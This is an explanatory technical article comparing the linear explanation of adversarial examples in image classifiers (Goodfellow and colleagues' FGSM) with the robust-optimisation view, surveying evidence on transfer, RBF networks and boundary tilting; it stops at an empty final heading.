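# Adversarial examples: the linear explanation and the robust-optimisation view compared

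## What an adversarial example is and what needs explaining

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, though a person would still give it the original label. Researchers have studied the effect most in image classifiers, which name what a picture shows. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), in which a network called GoogLeNet labels a photograph "panda". Goodfellow and colleagues then change the pixel values, each by at most about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The new picture looks the same to a person, but the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

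### Classifiers, losses and attacks

An image classifier is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. It takes a list x of d pixel values, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1, and outputs a probability for each possible label. The predicted label is the one with the highest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to y, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and 4.6 when it is 1%. Standard training chooses the weights that minimise the average loss on unaltered training images.

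Training computes how the loss responds to small changes in the weights. The same calculation can be applied to the pixel values while the weights are held fixed. The result is the input gradient, ∇ₓL, a list of d numbers, one per pixel value. Together they give the direction in which the loss rises fastest and the rate at which it rises. If the entry for one pixel value is 3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03. An attacker who has the input gradient can therefore tell whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the loss.

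In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) define the perturbation set S as the set of changes δ that an attacker is allowed to make. The attacker looks for the δ in S that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) largest. In practice S nearly always contains every change up to some size ε (epsilon). *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson, 2018), the notes of a lecture that Mądry gave at MIT, gives the two common ways of measuring size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image with d pixel values, a change of ε to every value has ℓ∞ size ε but ℓ2 size ε√d, so the gap between the two measures grows with the number of pixel values.

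Neither norm measures what a person sees. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that changing one corner pixel has the same ℓ∞ size as changing every pixel by the same amount. A slight rotation can change individual pixel values a lot without changing the label. Conversely, if ε is too large, the allowed perturbations can make an image impossible to label correctly. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change each value by more than 0.5 can turn the image uniformly grey.

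Real attackers don't limit their changes by a norm. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than using gradients to compute the changes. The set of all changes up to ε is therefore a laboratory convention, but it is useful because its exact definition lets two groups test the same claim.

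Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers. Black-box attacks can still be practical. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that one, and try the result on the real target. Researchers call it transfer when an adversarial example succeeds against a model other than the one it was made for.

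Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and a stated ε. The attack must be stated because no practical attack is certain to find the worst change in S. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 64.2% when they computed the changes on an independently trained copy of the network, and to 50.0% when they ran the same attack on the network itself. Every such figure is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against a perfect attacker, and the bound can be very loose. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

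### The three datasets

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of images. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour pictures, 10,000 of them for testing, in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its standard benchmark has 1,000 classes. Networks usually receive an ImageNet photograph as a square of 224 by 224 pixels.

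| Dataset | Image | Input dimension d | √d (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, three colour values per pixel | 3,072 | 55 |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, three colour values per pixel | 150,528 | 388 |

The usual ε on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 0.03 per colour value. If every value changes by that much, the ℓ2 size of the change is 1.74. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allow 0.3, almost ten times as much per pixel, because the images are nearly pure black and white and a digit stays readable under changes that would ruin a photograph. MNIST is therefore the least typical of the three datasets, and a defence that works there may well fail on colour pictures. Ordinary networks are still vulnerable on MNIST. A small one with standard training classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack at ε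 = 0.3.

### The discovery

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST traces them to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues and, separately, Lowd and Meek showed that adversarial examples exist for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues used gradients to find adversarial examples for linear models and small neural networks. The same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found them in the deep networks that had just begun to win image-recognition contests, and their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name.

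They took an image x, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the change r with the smallest ℓ2 norm that makes the network assign l to x + r, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so they minimised c‖r‖ + L(θ, x + r, l). The first term penalises the size of the change, and the second falls as the network's output gets closer to the wrong label. They used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and adjusted the constant c to keep the change small. Much later work instead fixes the size of the change at ε and looks for the change that raises the loss most.

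### What an explanation must cover

The changes are tiny. Szegedy and colleagues report an average distortion of 0.0065 for AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. This is the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Random noise of the same size does very little, so general fragility can't be the explanation. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely readable, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. It got none of the adversarial versions right, although their distortion was only about 0.06. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proved in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* that, for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial changes by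 a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. A linear classifier separates two classes by a flat boundary, and the shortest way across is perpendicular to it. Only about 1/√d of a random step's length is in that direction, so the step has to be roughly √d times as long to cross, which means several hundred times for an ImageNet-sized input. Deep networks are not linear classifiers, and how far such arguments apply to them is a large part of the dispute.

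Models often make these errors with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a maxout network (one whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) on MNIST with ε = 0.25. It misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. This needs explaining because one might expect low confidence on an image pushed just over a decision boundary. Confidence varies with the model, though. A shallow classifier under the same attack was wrong 99.9% of the time, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

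The same adversarial example often fools other models too. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves with no images in common and trained networks on each. At their original, minimal size, adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half fooled a network trained on the other about 6% of the time. Enlarging the changes to a distortion of 0.1 raised this to 43%, while noise of the same size caused errors on less than 3% of images. Goodfellow and colleagues add that when different models misclassify the same adversarial example, they often agree on the wrong label. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) infers that such examples exploit something in the data or the learning process, and not just the peculiarities of one set of weights.

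### The first guess: pockets of error

This is hard to reconcile with how well the networks do on ordinary test images. Tanay and Griffin call it a paradox that the classes seem well separated and yet seem to intersect everywhere. Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that the misclassified images form "pockets" of extremely low probability. These pockets would be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, but spread so densely through the space of images that one lies close to every picture. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers among the reals, and suspected that the high non-linearity of deep networks made them possible.

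Tanay and Griffin described a toy classifier that tries to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It answers correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. A test number drawn at random from the real line is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier's test accuracy is perfect. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. It is therefore logically possible for a classifier to have perfect test accuracy and still make errors right next to every test case.

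The guess fits the noise result well, since a random step would almost never land in a pocket. But Tanay and Griffin ask how training would produce a rule anything like the toy classifier's, and the 2013 paper has no detailed answer. Transfer is even harder to explain. Goodfellow and colleagues object that if the errors sit in tiny pockets that a very flexible network happens to have formed, there is no obvious reason why a second network, with a different design and different training images, should have pockets in the same places and give them the same labels. Finally, the spam filters of 2004 were linear, so the effect can't require extreme non-linearity.

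### Two questions

Explaining why adversarial examples exist is a different problem from training a model that has none, or at least none within a given perturbation set, and solving one need not solve the other. Belyaeva and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are unsurprising because standard training minimises the average loss on ordinary images and ignores attackers. This is correct and suggests changing the objective, but it leaves the cause open. An objective that ignores small perturbations is compatible with both robust and fragile networks, so we still need to explain why training so reliably produces fragile ones. In June 2026, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* still listed high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real data and specific properties of deep networks as candidate explanations, without choosing between them.

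In the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial examples arise because networks respond almost linearly to their input, so many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the output. A fast one-step attack (FGSM) follows from this explanation. Mądry and colleagues focus on training instead. In their min–max view, training should minimise the worst loss within the perturbation set, which they estimate with a many-step attack (PGD).

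## The linear explanation and its evidence

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that deep networks have adversarial examples because they are highly non-linear. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are instead too linear. They began with a classifier with no hidden layers, then argued that deep networks behave enough like it to be vulnerable in the same way. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, report that researchers often call this explanation the linearity hypothesis.

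### The dot-product argument

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. The sum is the dot product w·x, and its sign decides between two labels. When an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the score becomes

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ,

so it shifts by w·δ, whatever the image shows.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can set each entry of δ separately. The best choice is to add ε where the weight is positive and subtract ε where it is negative, which makes every product positive. The score then rises by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), which equals εmd if m is the average absolute weight.

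The limit ε applies to each pixel value separately, so it stays the same as the input dimension d increases, while the sum of the absolute weights grows in proportion to d if m stays the same. With enough dimensions, the attacker can therefore produce a large shift even when ε is smaller than the finest step of an 8-bit image file. Changes that small should not affect how an image is classified. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography" because the classifier responds to a faint signal that happens to line up with its weights, even though other signals in the image are much stronger.

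With d = 150,528 for an ImageNet photograph, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and the panda example's ε of 0.007, the score shifts by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the score is a logit, which for two labels is the logarithm of the odds between them, this shift changes the odds by a factor of about 36,000. A classifier that had given the correct label a probability of 99.9% would now give it less than 3%.

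Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on this classifier. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and the noise moves each pixel value up or down by 0.007 at random. The contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03. The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of √d, here 388. (If the weights follow a bell curve, the factor is about 0.8√d.) The argument therefore explains why noise is harmless without any further assumption.

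The weight of 0.01 is only an illustration. In the argument, the average weight also stays fixed as d grows, and Tanay and Griffin object that the ordinary score w·x then grows too.

### How nearly linear deep networks are

A deep network isn't a linear classifier, so the argument also assumes that the network's output changes almost linearly with its input over the short distances that an attack covers. In 2014 this was a hypothesis, which Goodfellow and colleagues supported by pointing to how people design networks. A ReLU, the most common unit, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. A network of ReLU or maxout units is piecewise linear, meaning that its output is exactly a linear function of the pixels until some unit switches. Designers chose such units because they make training easier. Older networks used sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response flattens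 at both ends, but practitioners tuned these to stay in the nearly straight middle stretch.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, consider a ReLU network with random weights, a fixed number of layers and one output whose sign is the label. They prove that, for any given input, a step along the gradient very probably flips the sign, and that the step's length relative to the input is at most a constant divided by √d. As in the linear explanation, the step works because the gradient hardly changes within a ball around the input that is larger than the step. But the theorem describes networks before training, and they leave open whether trained networks stay this close to linear. They also show that if the depth grows fast enough with d, a random network computes an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples.

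For trained networks, the best early evidence concerns the decision boundary, the surface on which two labels have equal scores. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the √d ratio from linear classifiers to any classifier with nearly flat boundaries. They measured flatness at each point on the boundary by the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies on one side of it. If even the smallest of these balls is large enough compared with the distance from the image to the boundary, random noise must be about √d times as long as the worst-case change to alter the label. This condition is weaker than linearity, because the scores can be nonlinear as long as the boundary is nearly flat.

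Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can choose the worst change only within a random subspace of m dimensions. This attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the minimum, which is only ten times as long with 1% of the dimensions. They tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on two larger networks with ImageNet. Down to m = d/100, the average result stayed within 10% of the formula. However, the theorem requires flatter boundaries as m shrinks. Two-dimensional slices through one network's boundaries suggested that they were flat enough at m = d/1,000, but for an ImageNet photograph that is still about 150 dimensions, not a single random direction. The √d ratio also doesn't determine either of the two distances it compares, so a classifier whose boundaries were all far from its images would have the same ratio but no small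 adversarial examples.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) tests a more precise prediction. If an attacker can change only a random tenth of the pixel values, a linear classifier's absolute weights on those values add up to about a tenth of the total. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker therefore needs ten times the ε for the same success. Under an ℓ2 limit, the same reasoning gives a factor of √10. Godfrey and colleagues attacked convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, varying both ε and the fraction of pixel values. When they rescaled ε by the linear formula, the success curves for different fractions nearly overlapped. The linear model gave the right rescaling for both norms, which makes a coincidence unlikely. The rule held less well under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. The experiment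 varied how much of an image the attacker controls, not the size of the image, so it tests local linearity more directly than the role of input dimension.

Linear theory also describes a small non-linear model on artificial data fairly well. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) tests a two-layer ReLU network with 256 hidden units in place of a linear classifier. As in the linear theory, the network's error under attack grows with overparameterisation, which means having more adjustable parameters than the data can determine.

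### The fast gradient sign method

If networks are nearly linear, an attacker shouldn't need the slow search that Szegedy and colleagues used. For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓL(θ, x, y).

This first-order expansion treats the loss as a linear function of δ, with the input gradient in the place of the weights. The earlier reasoning then gives the best change under an ℓ∞ limit:

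δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. If the gradient's first three entries are 3, −0.5 and 0.01, and ε is 0.007, the attack adds 0.007 to the first and third pixel values and subtracts 0.007 from the second. Only the sign of each entry affects the step, because the limit lets the attacker move every pixel value by the full ε. The expansion predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The attack takes one gradient calculation, and for a linear classifier with two labels it finds the worst change the limit allows.

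The table gives the results of the 2014 experiments, which applied FGSM to a range of models with ε = 0.25 on MNIST and ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 ε applies to preprocessed pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it isn't comparable with the 8/255 that is usual now.

| Model | Dataset | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (no hidden layer) | MNIST | 99.9% | 79.3% |
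| Maxout network | MNIST | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 97.5% | not given |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST | 91.1% | not given |
| Maxout trained with noise of exactly ±ε | MNIST | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout trained with noise between −ε and ε | MNIST | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| RBF network (no hidden layer) | MNIST | 55.4% | 1.2% |
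| Maxout trained on FGSM examples | MNIST | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Goodfellow and colleagues count the success of an attack as crude as FGSM as evidence for linearity. It is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, since a single step of fixed length would seldom land in one. It is weaker evidence that linearity is the cause, because one step can also succeed on a curved loss surface, as long as the loss is higher at the end of the step than at the start. Even so, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a study of training data deliberately made useless to models, measures a network's linearity by how much accuracy it loses under FGSM, and so assumes the link that the 2014 experiments were meant to support.

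A more direct test is to follow the network's output as ε grows. Goodfellow and colleagues did this for a single image of a 4 and a single maxout network. They moved the image along the FGSM direction and plotted the network's ten logits, the scores it converts into label probabilities. The curves were visibly made of straight pieces, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) tested linearity on every MNIST test image, using a version of FGSM with an ℓ2 limit. They compared the smallest ε that would change the label if the logits were linear with the smallest ε that actually changed it. The two values agreed closely when ε was small and less well when it was larger.

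Cubuk and colleagues nevertheless prefer a different cause. The smallest successful ε is roughly the gap between the two highest logits divided by the rate at which the attack closes that gap. They found that many images have very small gaps, so the error that an attack adds grows almost in proportion to ε. This held for linear models, deep networks and even a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. They therefore attribute adversarial examples to the networks' uncertainty between their top two labels rather than to depth or high dimension. But the dot-product argument concerns the rate at which the gap closes. This rate differs between networks and is where the input dimension would have its effect, and we can infer little about it from a shared growth pattern. The two accounts are compatible, and the measurements support a linear response at small ε.

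The linear explanation becomes less accurate at larger ε. Akhtar and Mian cite an experiment in which FGSM made an ImageNet network misclassify about 63–69% of images for every ε between 2/255 and 32/255. If the logits kept changing linearly, a sixteenfold increase in ε should have raised the error much further.

A linear-like model should also assign confident labels to meaningless inputs, because a linear score keeps rising as the input moves away from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by feeding 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to models trained on MNIST, counting any label with a probability above 50% as an error. The maxout network was wrong on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%, and the softmax classifier was wrong on 59.8%.

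### The rival explanations tested in 2014

Generative training isn't enough by itself to protect a classifier from adversarial examples. The multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), a generative model, misclassified only 0.88% of unaltered MNIST digits but 97.5% of those altered with FGSM. This result counts against the rival idea that classifiers fail because they learn only to separate the classes. On that view, a generative model might recognise an altered digit as strange because it also learns what the images look like. Goodfellow and colleagues allow that another form of generative training might help.

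Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks didn't remove their vulnerability to adversarial examples, as it should have if the vulnerability came from each network's own quirks. The ensemble still misclassified 91.1% of images when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when it targeted a single member. The linear explanation predicts this, since averaging nearly linear functions gives another nearly linear function. However, all twelve networks had the same design and training images and differed only in their random choices during training, so the test doesn't rule out some benefit from a more varied ensemble.

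Training on noisy images barely helped against adversarial examples. Noise that is as likely to raise a pixel value as to lower it has an average dot product of zero with any weight vector, so it rarely points in the direction that an attacker would choose.

### Radial basis function networks

If linearity is the problem, a strongly non-linear model should resist adversarial examples better. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, in which each unit stores a template μ and responds more strongly the closer the input is to it. In the simplest form the response is exp(−b‖x − μ‖²), where b is a positive number. It equals 1 at the template and falls quickly towards zero in every direction, whereas a linear unit's response keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of its weights.

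The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM examples, but its average confidence in the wrong labels was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered test images. It made no errors on the Gaussian noise images. Goodfellow and colleagues call such networks "naturally immune", meaning that they have low confidence when an attack succeeds. By the usual definition, though, the misclassified images are still adversarial examples, whatever the network's confidence. The test also favours non-linear models. FGSM relies on a linear approximation, so it is weakest where a model is least linear, and a stronger attack might have been more effective.

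### Why adversarial examples transfer

Transfer was the main difficulty for the idea of pockets, and Goodfellow and colleagues regard explaining it as one of the linear explanation's chief advantages. In a linear model, the direction of the change matters, not the exact point it reaches. Any change whose dot product with the loss gradient is positive will raise the loss, and a large enough one will alter the label. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, and the regions of two models can easily overlap. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that models also agree on the wrong label because all networks trained on a task resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Different halves of a training set produce nearly the same linear classifier, and therefore nearly the same errors.

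Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear explanation with adversarial examples made for a deep maxout network on MNIST. Where both models made an error, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. The linear explanation predicts more agreement from the softmax classifier, but 54.3% is still high for a model that is supposed to be non-linear, since there are nine wrong digits to choose from. They infer that the RBF network has a strong linear component. Resemblance between digits could also explain part of the agreement, because almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a damaged 4 for a 9 than for a 0.

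Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, including Goodfellow, measured how broad the shared regions are in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They looked for many mutually perpendicular changes that all fool the same network. Under the linear approximation, if a full step along the gradient raises the loss k times as much as needed to fool the network, at most about k² perpendicular steps of the same length can each raise it enough. For a fully connected network on MNIST and an ℓ2 limit of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly, they found an average of 44 such directions per image. About 25 of these also fooled a second, deeper network. Random changes within the space spanned by these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets.

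The results were less favourable for convolutional networks, which are closer to those in practical use. Tramèr and colleagues found an average of only 15 directions for these networks, and only about two of them transferred.

They also tried a change that required no trained network. To test classifiers that tell 3s from 7s, they computed the average 3 and the average 7 and moved each test image towards the other class along the difference between the two averages. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, but only from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. So a simple linear direction in the data misleads quite different models, as the idea of a common linear classifier implies, but it explains much less of a convolutional network's behaviour.

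Tramèr and colleagues then made transfer fail by altering two central pixels so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear classifier can't use this clue, because neither pixel is informative alone, but a quadratic classifier can use the product of the two. Before the alteration, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two classifiers. Afterwards both were still easy to fool, but adversarial examples made for one no longer fooled the other. Vulnerability alone therefore doesn't guarantee transfer, which also depends on the models having learned similar things from the data.

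Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) present the most direct challenge to this explanation in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They compared five networks on 100 ImageNet photographs that all five classified correctly. If adversarial changes transfer because they line up with weights that the networks share, the networks' input gradients should point in similar directions, but Liu and colleagues found them almost perpendicular. Even so, attacking one network using changes with a root-mean-square size of about 23 out of 255 reduced the others' accuracy to between 5% and 39%. When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong label, a second network gave that label in at most 4% of cases.

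The linear explanation can be partly defended against this evidence. In 150,528 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.003, so a cosine that looks like zero may still be well above chance. With changes as large as Liu and colleagues used, a slight alignment might be enough for adversarial examples to transfer. They also found that the five networks' decision boundaries lie close together around a sample image, which is a more direct reason for transfer than similar gradients.

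Experiments that control gradient alignment show that it affects transfer. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), pairs of small networks learned MNIST with an extra training goal that made their gradients either parallel or perpendicular. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports the same tendency on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) adds a second factor, the size of the target model's input gradients, which determines how much damage a given change to the input does.

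Recent work supports the general idea that models learn similar functions more than it supports the idea that they all resemble one linear classifier. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. Changes to an image's pixels transferred between the networks almost without loss, but changes to the networks' internal signals mostly didn't. The paper attributes this to the networks computing similar outputs from the same pixels but representing the images differently inside. This explanation doesn't require linearity, because two networks that compute the same function share all their adversarial examples, however curved the function is. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports strong transfer between closely related designs, such as smaller and larger versions of one network,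 and weaker transfer between unrelated ones. If every network resembled the same linear classifier, transfer should depend less on design than it does in these results.

### What the explanation predicts about defences

The linear explanation's most distinctive prediction is that less linear models should resist attack. The RBF network was the first example, subject to the reservations above. Adding random noise during training or averaging many networks should do little to improve resistance, since neither makes a model less linear. The 2014 results were consistent with this.

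If FGSM comes close to finding the worst change, training on FGSM examples should make a network more robust without a slow search for better ones. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on unaltered images and the loss on their FGSM versions, and recomputed the attack as the weights changed. The maxout network's error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Adversarial examples made from the original network caused errors on 19.6% of images in the new one, so its resistance wasn't limited to attacks computed from its own gradients. A larger network trained this way averaged 0.78% error on unaltered digits, compared with 0.94% for the original network without adversarial training. But average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%, and multi-step attacks later broke networks trained this way.

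They expected this remedy to work only for networks with hidden layers. A linear classifier can't give different labels to different training images and also keep its output constant around each one. A network with enough hidden units can represent such a function, but standard training gives it no reason to, so the fault would lie in the function that training finds rather than in what deep networks can compute.

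The last prediction is that models that are easy to train will also be easy to fool, because near-linearity causes both. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped that better optimisation methods would one day make strongly non-linear networks trainable. Yet when they tried several networks with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, every one that was non-linear enough to resist attack had a high error even on its training images.

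## Does linearity in high dimensions suffice?

Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that deep networks are nearly linear and that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples". Experiments by Cubuk and colleagues and by Godfrey and colleagues support the first claim over small distances, but they don't test the second. Tanay and Griffin disputed the second claim in 2016 using linear classifiers, so a lack of linearity could not explain their results.

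### Three objections

The largest shift an attacker can make to the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, d. But the score itself, w·x, is also a sum of d terms. Tanay and Griffin argue that if weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, the score also grows in proportion to d, so the ratio of shift to score stays constant. This ratio matters because the label changes only if the shift reverses the score's sign, so a shift of 10 changes the label of an image whose score is −2 but not of one whose score is −500.

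Tanay and Griffin tested whether increasing the dimension makes adversarial changes less visible. They used MNIST 3s and 7s and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the flat boundary with the widest gap between two classes. They trained one SVM on the original 28 × 28 images and another on versions enlarged to 200 × 200 by interpolation, with a little random noise added at both sizes. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Making the SVM misclassify 99% of the test digits required a change with an ℓ2 size of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Spread evenly, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the change was about equally visible even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

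Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in 10,000 dimensions on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each 100 × 100 pixel image has random noise in its left half and a right half that is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly, with weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right, so it effectively measures the average brightness of the right half. To get a black half classified as white, an attacker must raise every pixel there by about 0.5, and by then a person can also see that the image is halfway to the other class. Enlarging the images wouldn't reduce the change needed per pixel. Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is artificial, but a single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that linearity in high dimensions suffices.

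Their third objection is that the adversarial examples of linear models on MNIST differ from those of deep networks. The changes to the digits are visible and look like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas the change that made GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon is invisible and looks like noise. If linearity were the whole cause, it would be odd for truly linear models to be harder to fool than deep networks.

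In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues tried to vary linearity by itself. They strengthened weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, and attacked the resulting networks. This clearly affected confidence, but the effect on accuracy was inconclusive. That is what one would expect if weight decay changes a model's steepness and not its linearity. For example, halving the weights and constant term of a linear classifier halves its logits and so lowers its confidence, but doesn't move its decision boundary or make it any less linear.

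### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values. A classifier's test accuracy depends on where its boundary runs within that part. Outside it, the boundary can tilt until it passes very close to the images, in directions in which they barely vary.

Two pixels are enough to show the effect. Suppose the first pixel is 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and the second is 0 in every image. A classifier with the score x₁ − 0.5 labels every image correctly, and an attacker has to change the first pixel by 0.5 to flip the label. Adding 10x₂ to the score doesn't change the label of any real image, but it lets an attacker flip the label of any image in the first class by raising the second pixel by slightly more than 0.05.

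Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt by comparing a classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. The nearest-centroid classifier's weight vector is the difference between the two averages. The deviation angle δ is the angle between that vector and the weight vector of the classifier being measured. If the averages are a distance D apart and the boundary passes midway between them, each average lies (D/2)·cos δ from the boundary. This distance is D/2 when δ is zero and falls towards zero as δ approaches 90°.

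A large tilt of the decision boundary can leave accuracy almost unchanged. For normally distributed data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of that in another, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of the data.

On the 3s and 7s, the tilt depended on regularisation, which for an SVM means accepting some errors on the training images in return for a wider gap between the classes. The strongest of seven settings gave a deviation angle of about 4°, and the weakest about 83°. At 83°, if the boundary still passes midway between the class averages, it is about an eighth as far from the average digit as an untilted boundary would be. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. In the three weakest settings, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights shifted towards directions in which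 the images vary little and began to look like random noise.

Tanay and Griffin got a similar result on the half-noise images after replacing 5% of them with pure noise. An SVM that tolerated errors had a deviation angle of 3° and very weak adversarial examples. One that had to fit every training image had an angle of 87°, and barely perceptible, noise-like changes fooled it. Both classifiers were linear and trained on the same 10,000-dimensional images, so neither linearity nor dimension can explain the difference between them.

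They suggest that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of this tilting, caused by overfitting. The evidence for tilting is stronger than the evidence for overfitting. When they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before fitting the SVM, its test error was only 1.2%, yet its deviation angle was about 86°. Rescaling the principal directions of variation instead (PCA whitening) gave a test error of 1.5% and an angle of almost 90°, with adversarial changes on the order of 10⁻¹⁸. Random noise could also fool that classifier, which makes it a poor model of a deep network. Still, both results show that a strongly tilted classifier can do well on test images, and that a weight penalty limits the tilt only when the weights apply directly to pixels, which most of a deep network's weights don't.

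### When the shift outgrows the score

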